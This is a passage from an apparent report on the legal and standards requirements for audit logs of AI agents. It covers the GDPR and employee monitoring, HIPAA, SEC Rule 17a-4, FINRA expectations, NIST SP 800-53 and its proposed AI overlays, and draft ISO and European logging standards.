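An audit trail also records how employees work. The invented log shows what clerk-04 asked and when, and how quickly the clerk answered each approval request. A reviewer needs these facts to detect careless approvals, but a manager could also use them to rank staff by speed. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for this monitoring. Consent is rarely suitable because employees may feel unable to refuse, so companies usually have to show that a legitimate interest outweighs the intrusion. They must also tell staff about the monitoring, and assess its effects beforehand if it is likely to create a high risk to people's rights.

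National law can add to these duties. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him for using it privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in the engineer's favour under the privacy protections of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the national courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. A company that logs conversations with an agent should tell staff whether it stores their words, who can read them and for what purpose. It can also log staff under pseudonyms and let only people investigating an incident see the list that links pseudonyms to names.

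### Health data and broker-dealers in the United States

The HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. It makes no exception for AI, so it covers an agent that reads patients' correspondence. It does not specify which fields a log must contain. Because the rule requires organisations to examine activity as well as record it, a complete log that nobody reviews does not satisfy it.

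The retention period is less clear. EPC Group, a consultancy, cites HIPAA's six-year documentation requirement. The rule applies that period to policies and to the actions and assessments that an organisation must document. It does not name raw log entries, so whether they must all be kept for six years is open to interpretation. After taking legal advice, a hospital could reasonably keep its log review reports for six years and the text of patients' messages for less time.

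SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications relating to their business for three years. *Control 3.2*, part of an unofficial guide for financial firms that use Copilot, counts Copilot chat history among these communications. That is a cautious reading, since the rule was written for communications between people and does not specify whether it covers prompts to a machine. An email to a client is clearly covered, even if an agent drafted it.

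The rule also governs how firms store electronic records. *Control 1.7* in the same guide explains that a firm can use write-once storage or, since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, an audit-trail alternative. "Audit trail" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It is a history of changes to a stored record that lets the firm recreate the original, and it need not show why an agent took an action.

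*Control 1.7* also reports that FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, says in its 2026 oversight report that it expects firms to keep prompts, model state and chains of reasoning. FINRA's annual reports can show what examiners will ask about, but they do not amend the rules.

### Official standards

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it, and a contract can make it binding on a supplier, but it is voluntary for most private companies. Its audit controls require a record to show what happened, when and where it happened, the source and outcome of the event, and who or what was involved. Other controls cover protecting, reviewing and retaining the log.

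The catalogue's requirements are closer to the lean record than to full text. One optional addition limits the personal data in audit records to what a privacy assessment has identified. Recording the content of a user's session is a separate control, which organisations should apply in consultation with legal counsel. The catalogue covers systems in general, so a company has to adapt it to agents. In the invented example of changed bank details, "source" could mean the clerk, the service account or the invoice, and a useful record needs all three.

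In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of *overlays* that would adapt the catalogue to AI, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. An overlay selects controls and explains how to apply them to one kind of system. The agent overlays could remove some of this ambiguity, but private companies would have to follow them only if a law or contract required it.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the draft stage by 2025. Sharif claims to support this standard but describes it as a 2023 publication on AI life-cycle processes, a different subject, so the claim is no evidence that a log in Sharif's draft format would meet it.

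European standards bodies are also drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight and is meant to support the AI Act. If the EU formally recognises the finished standard, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though companies could still comply in another way. Until then, a company with a high-risk agent has to work out for itself which events Article 12 requires it to record, and would do well to write down its reasons.
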